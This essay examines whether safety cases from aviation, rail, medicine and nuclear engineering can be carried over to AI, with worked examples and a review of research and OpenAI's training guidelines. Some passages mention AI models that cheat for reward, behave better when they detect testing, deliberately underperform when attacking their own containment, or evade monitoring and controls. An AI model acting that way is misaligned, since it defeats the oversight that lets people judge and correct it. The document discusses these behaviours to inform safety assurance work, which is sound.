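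The ALARP principle, under which operators reduce risks as far as reasonably practicable, is also harder to apply to AI. Feakins and colleagues observe that if a model had even a negligible chance of causing human extinction, the harm would appear to be infinitely severe. They suggest ALARP as a solution, because it lets an operator stop when the cost of further precautions would be far out of proportion to their benefit. However, no cost is out of proportion to an infinite harm, so somebody would still have to set an absolute criterion for how small the probability must be.

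AI researchers can also misuse another industry's decisions as precedents. Clymer and colleagues suggest that reviewers read a "risk case", an argument that a system is dangerous, alongside the developer's safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that authorities such as the British defence ministry have considered risk cases and rejected them. But they also say that those risk cases were meant to replace safety cases, so the ministry's decision is weak evidence against using both.

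### One argument for the model and another for its use

Habli and colleagues at the University of York think research on frontier safety cases pays too little attention to where people will use a model. Safety engineers normally treat safety as a property of a system in a particular setting. The BIG ("balanced, integrated and grounded") argument therefore links several safety arguments at different levels.

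The top level concerns ethics, including whether the people who bear the risks also share the benefits. The second concerns the whole system, such as an autonomous ferry with its staff and the busy water around it. The third concerns the AI model, and the argument differs between models trained for a single task and general-purpose models. A company could use the same argument about a general-purpose model in the safety cases for several products, but each product would need its own system argument.

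One of the York examples, a satellite that looks for wildfires and alerts the emergency services, includes an equivalence argument. The satellite must identify 95% of the active fires that its instrument captures in the area of interest, and it must not raise false alarms more often than the current alert service, which averages 52 a month. The detection requirement is absolute, while the false-alarm requirement uses the existing service as a reference system. This is reasonable because the fire services already cope with that many false alarms. But if they keep the old service running as well, they could receive 104 a month even though the new system meets its requirement.

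### Two hospital systems

Lee and colleagues, whose team includes researchers at the Australian science agency CSIRO, reviewed 112 studies and sorted the claims, arguments and evidence in them. One kind of reasoning they describe is analogy. In their example, a new diagnostic tool has the same model architecture and data-checking process as a tool that hospitals have used safely for two years. Only the interface has changed, so the developer infers that the new tool is safe.

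The argument is stronger for some hazards than for others. If the trained model is identical, two years of use are relevant evidence about how often it misreads a scan, but much weaker evidence about how often doctors misinterpret its output. For example, if the old interface displayed "60% chance of a tumour" and the new one shows an amber light, a doctor who would have ordered another scan at 60% may decide that amber means waiting.

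The developer also has to check that the models are identical, because two models can share an architecture but have different parameters. A new model trained on scans from other hospitals may make different mistakes.

Lee and colleagues warn that analogies weaken as systems diverge in architecture or context. They recommend analogy mainly for the early stages of a safety case, before the developer has enough test results. Knowing where the older system failed can then help the developer choose which tests to run first.

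In another of their examples, a developer considers a new language model safe because it does at least as well on safety benchmarks as widely used models such as ChatGPT and Gemini. This argument is less convincing. It assumes that widely used models are safe, and it usually involves rivals' closed models, which the EU's Code of Practice would almost never accept as references.

Only nine of the 112 studies explicitly use comparative arguments. Lee and colleagues found that "no worse than" claims are often made without stating whether anyone had shown the baseline to be safe, or how much worse the new system would have to be to fail.

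The researchers applied their approach to a government pilot in which OpenAI's GPT-4o model replaced one of the two people who score each supplier's bid. A bid has no objectively correct score, so they measured how consistent the two reviewers were. On 200 synthetic tenders, the average inconsistency was 3.0% for two people and 2.8% for a person and the model. They concluded that the new arrangement was no worse than the old one.

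The improvement of 0.2 percentage points, less than half a tender in 200, is too small to mean much. Consistency also doesn't guarantee accuracy. If human reviewers tend to favour large suppliers and the model does too, they will agree more often without making better decisions, so the researchers had good reason to measure fairness as well.

### OpenAI's guidelines for training

Most proposals concern the decision to release a model. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, applies safety cases to reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for doing well. OpenAI wants structured safety documents to be a condition for continuing any such training of frontier models. It calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear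 power will be hard, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* summarises the guidelines. Developers should:

- check training tasks so that models do not earn rewards for cheating
- isolate the model, and have models from the same training run attack the barriers to find gaps
- monitor the model's actions live, and pause the run automatically if it does something dangerous
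- keep records that the model cannot alter
- track how often models recognise that they are being tested, and set limits at which work must stop.

None of these measures relies on comparison with an earlier model or another system. For example, a limit on how often models recognise tests is an absolute criterion. Absolute criteria are sensible for a company whose agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July.

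The guidelines do not cover the use of a finished model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, lists safety cases among the company's new processes.

### Objections to borrowing, and replies

Critics of borrowing safety cases from other industries can point to several differences between AI models and the systems for which engineers developed safety cases. One is that nobody writes a full specification of what a language model should do. Developers train the model to predict text, whereas an engineer can check an aircraft's control software against a written description of what it should do.

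The reply is that a safety case can work with requirements about particular hazards. Habli and colleagues describe a program that learned to recommend drug doses for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A sudden change in the dose of one drug can cause dangerous blood pressure or an irregular heartbeat. The researchers counted large changes between consecutive doses, penalised them during training and counted again:

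| | Dose changes that were large |
|---|---|
| Doctors | 3% |
| Original program | 35% |
| Retrained program | 8% |

The researchers could reduce this hazard without specifying the right dose for every patient. But the retrained program still made large changes nearly three times as often as doctors treating the same patients, so it would fail an equivalence test on this measure. A general-purpose model also has many more hazards to list than a program that recommends doses.

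That leads to a second objection: developers discover many of a model's capabilities only after training it, so a list of hazards written before training cannot include an ability that nobody expected. Lee and colleagues reply that the developer should make a limited claim, for instance that the model is safe for certain tasks under certain controls, and keep testing. When a test exposes a new failure, the developer looks for the cause, corrects it and measures the remaining risk.

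Some controls work whatever the model has learned. For example, a model with no network connection cannot send files over the internet. A safety case based on such a control depends less on knowing the model's abilities, but the developer needs strong evidence that there is no connection, because a more capable model may find a route that the engineers overlooked.

Updates create a different problem. A hospital may build its diagnostic tool on a language model owned by another company, which can change the model without telling anyone. The hospital's test results then describe a model that it no longer uses. Lee and colleagues propose tying each safety claim to a version, repeating the tests after every update and setting thresholds for the results that trigger a review when crossed. At most about 10% of the studies they examined linked safety claims to monitoring after deployment.

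The hospital cannot repeat its tests if it does not know that the model has changed. It could ask for a contract that requires notice of every update and keeps the old version available during testing. A small hospital might not have the bargaining power to get one, which would be a good reason to choose a model it can run on its own computers.

Open-ended use is harder to address, because a safety case normally starts from a stated operating context. Habli and colleagues therefore separate the model from its use. A developer can show with high confidence that a model does not hide its behaviour during tests or undermine human oversight, since either would be a concern in any setting. The deployer then assesses the other risks in a particular setting. This works well for a company whose staff use the model to summarise internal documents, but less well for a public chatbot, because users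 decide what to ask and the developer has to deal with many contexts at once.

The last objection is that a model may act against the people assessing it. A worn brake performs just as badly when an inspector is watching, but some models behave better when they think they are being tested. Developers can respond by assuming that the model is hostile and showing that it still could not get past their controls. OpenAI's guidelines apply this idea by having models attack the barriers that contain them, but a hostile model might deliberately do badly at that task too.

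This objection has the weakest reply. Security engineers are used to intelligent opponents, but Feakins and colleagues note that safety cases and security cases have historically been separate and that the two fields differ significantly. Developers may therefore have to learn more from security than from nuclear or aviation safety.

Defenders of borrowing can accept much of this and still argue that the form of a safety case transfers even where its evidence does not. Lee and colleagues designed their templates on this principle, so a developer keeps the structure that connects claims, arguments and evidence but supplies new claims and evidence for each system. To complete the structure, the developer has to state what the system is for and why the test results support the claim, which is useful for a chatbot as well as a reactor.

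However, a company can fill in the structure without thinking about safety. The inquiry into the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006 warned that a safety case can become a bureaucratic exercise. Feakins and colleagues report that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks safety cases encourage bad reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They reply that a proper safety case collects evidence about risk throughout development. A reviewer could test whether a developer has done this by asking which design decisions it changed because of the safety case.

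### A warehouse detector on a train

The following example uses an invented product and mostly invented figures to show how much of an existing safety case can carry over to another industry. A manufacturer makes a camera with AI software that recognises people and signals a vehicle to brake when somebody is in the way. The camera has worked for three years on driverless vehicles in warehouses, and the manufacturer now offers it to a railway.

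A vehicle that travels at speed *v* and brakes at a constant rate *a* needs a distance of *v*²/2*a* to stop:

- **Warehouse vehicle**, at 2 metres per second with braking at 2 metres per second squared: 2² / (2 × 2) = 1 metre
- **Train**, at 100 kilometres per hour (27.8 metres per second) with braking at 0.7 metres per second squared: 27.8² / (2 × 0.7) ≈ 550 metres

As in railway cross-acceptance, the engineers start from the existing safety case, describe the new setting and list the differences:

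| | Warehouse vehicle | Train |
|---|---|---|
| Braking distance | 1 metre | about 550 metres |
| Time to stop | 1 second | 40 seconds |
| Conditions | indoor lighting | darkness, fog, rain and low sun |
| People in the way | trained workers in bright vests | anyone, including children |
| Backup | bumper that stops the vehicle on contact | none that acts in time |
| Effect of a false alarm | a short pause | emergency braking with passengers on board |

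The most serious difference is distance. A worker who appears 400 pixels tall at 5 metres from the camera would be less than 4 pixels tall at 550 metres, because apparent height is inversely proportional to distance. A lens with twenty times the magnification would increase this to about 70 pixels, but it would show only a narrow strip of the view, and on a curve the track ahead might be outside the picture.

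The warehouse record contains no detections at 550 metres, so it provides no more evidence about the train than Ariane 4's flights did about Ariane 5.

Better detection would not solve the whole problem either. If someone steps onto the track 100 metres ahead, the train will still be travelling at about 90 kilometres per hour when it reaches them, even if the brakes act at once. Fences would do more good in these cases than a better camera.

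False alarms also matter much more on a railway than in a warehouse. Software that processes ten images a second and wrongly reports a person in one image out of 100,000 will raise a false alarm about every three hours. A warehouse can tolerate a vehicle that pauses that often. A railway with 50 trains that each run ten hours a day would have 180 needless emergency stops daily, any of which could throw standing passengers to the floor.

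The engineers can now sort the contents of the warehouse safety case:

| Part of the warehouse case | Use for the train |
|---|---|
| Development process | Keep |
| Evidence that the software tools work | Keep, if the engineers use the tools in the same way |
| Methods of testing images | Keep some, and run the tests again |
| Detection performance | Redo |
| Response to a failure | Redo |
| Acceptance criterion | Never applied to trains |

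The development process, which includes code review, version control and fault recording, is as useful for a railway product as for a warehouse one. But if the manufacturer retrains the software to recognise distant people, the old records only cover checks on an earlier version, and the team has to apply the same process to the new one.

Some test methods are also worth keeping. Habli and colleagues describe a technique in which engineers gradually add haze or blur to an image, or change its contrast, until the software fails. The railway can use the same technique, but it needs new results. In the York example, which compared several models, the one that performed best on clear images was no longer the best once the researchers added enough haze. A manufacturer that chose its software for well-lit warehouses might therefore need a different version for foggy railway lines.

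Detection performance needs new tests because the York method only supports the claim that a model meets its safety requirements "in the defined environment". For the train, that environment includes people hundreds of metres away in the dark.

The response to a failure also needs a new design. When a warehouse vehicle's camera stops working, the vehicle can brake, because it will stop a second later. A train would travel another 550 metres without the camera and might stop in a tunnel, where passengers could be hard to evacuate. The railway might prefer to warn the driver and slow the train.

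The acceptance criterion never applied to trains. Suppose the warehouse accepted the detector because it missed at most one person in 1,000, and the bumper prevented injury 99% of the time when it did. The vehicle would then injure at most one in 100,000 of the people it met. Without an effective bumper, a train with the same detector would hit up to one in 1,000, a hundred times as many, and most of them would probably die.

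Improving the detector a hundredfold would restore the old number, but the railway would still have no reason to accept it, because the warehouse had accepted it for injuries to trained workers at walking pace. The European railway limit of one failure in a billion hours is for accidents with multiple deaths, so it does not settle the question either, and the railway has to set its own criterion for people on the track.

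The manufacturer could make the move much easier by starting in a depot. At 5 kilometres per hour, the same train stops in about 1.4 metres, and most of the people around it are trained staff. Much more of the warehouse evidence would then be relevant, although the manufacturer would still need to test the detector there in the dark and the rain. Success in the depot would give the manufacturer useful experience but would not show that the detector works on the main line.

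### Reusing evidence under another standard

Companies that sell conventional software to several industries already have to do this kind of sorting. Safety assurance can take years and a lot of money, according to *Reuse in re certification of systems*, which describes efforts to create a common certification model for cars, railways, aircraft and other fields. Each industry has its own standards, so even a company with good evidence may have to present it differently to each regulator.

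In *Reuse of safety certification artefacts across standards and domains*, Ruiz, Juez and colleagues (2017) noted that reuse across industries had received little attention and that engineers had no guidance for it. They proposed that engineers systematically analyse the similarities between standards and map one to the other. If a railway standard requires one colleague to review a design, for example, an aviation standard might require a reviewer from outside the team. The map would show that the existing review covers part of the aviation requirement and that the company still needs an outside review.

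In *An industrial experience in cross domain assurance projects*, Ruiz, Larrucea and colleagues describe a case in which engineers reused a railway software component in avionics.

Evidence about software tools may be easier to transfer between industries. Engineers use tools to write and check programs, and a faulty tool can introduce a fault or fail to find one. Gallina, Kashiyarandi and colleagues note in *Enabling Cross-domain Reuse of Tool Qualification Certification Artefacts* that standards such as DO-178C, for aircraft software, and IEC 61508 prescribe how companies must qualify their tools. A program that translates code for a processor should work the same way for a train as for an aircraft if both projects use the same version, settings and processor.

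Companies may have to sort their evidence again even if they stay in the same industry, because standards change. In *Reusing (Safety-oriented) Compliance Artifacts while Recertifying*, Castellanos-Ardila and Gallina study how to reuse material from automated compliance checks after a standard is revised. They use ISO 14971, a standard for managing medical device risks.

These methods can save a company from repeating work, but a mapping between standards covers only what the standards require. The person detector could have a document for every railway requirement and still miss a child at 550 metres if nobody had tested it at that distance.

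AI developers have a more basic difficulty. Engineers in other industries derive detailed safety requirements from established standards, but Feakins and colleagues point out that frontier AI does not yet have such standards. A developer can still map its evidence to the EU's Code of Practice or to its own safety framework. But if the framework omits a hazard, the map will not reveal that evidence about that hazard is missing.
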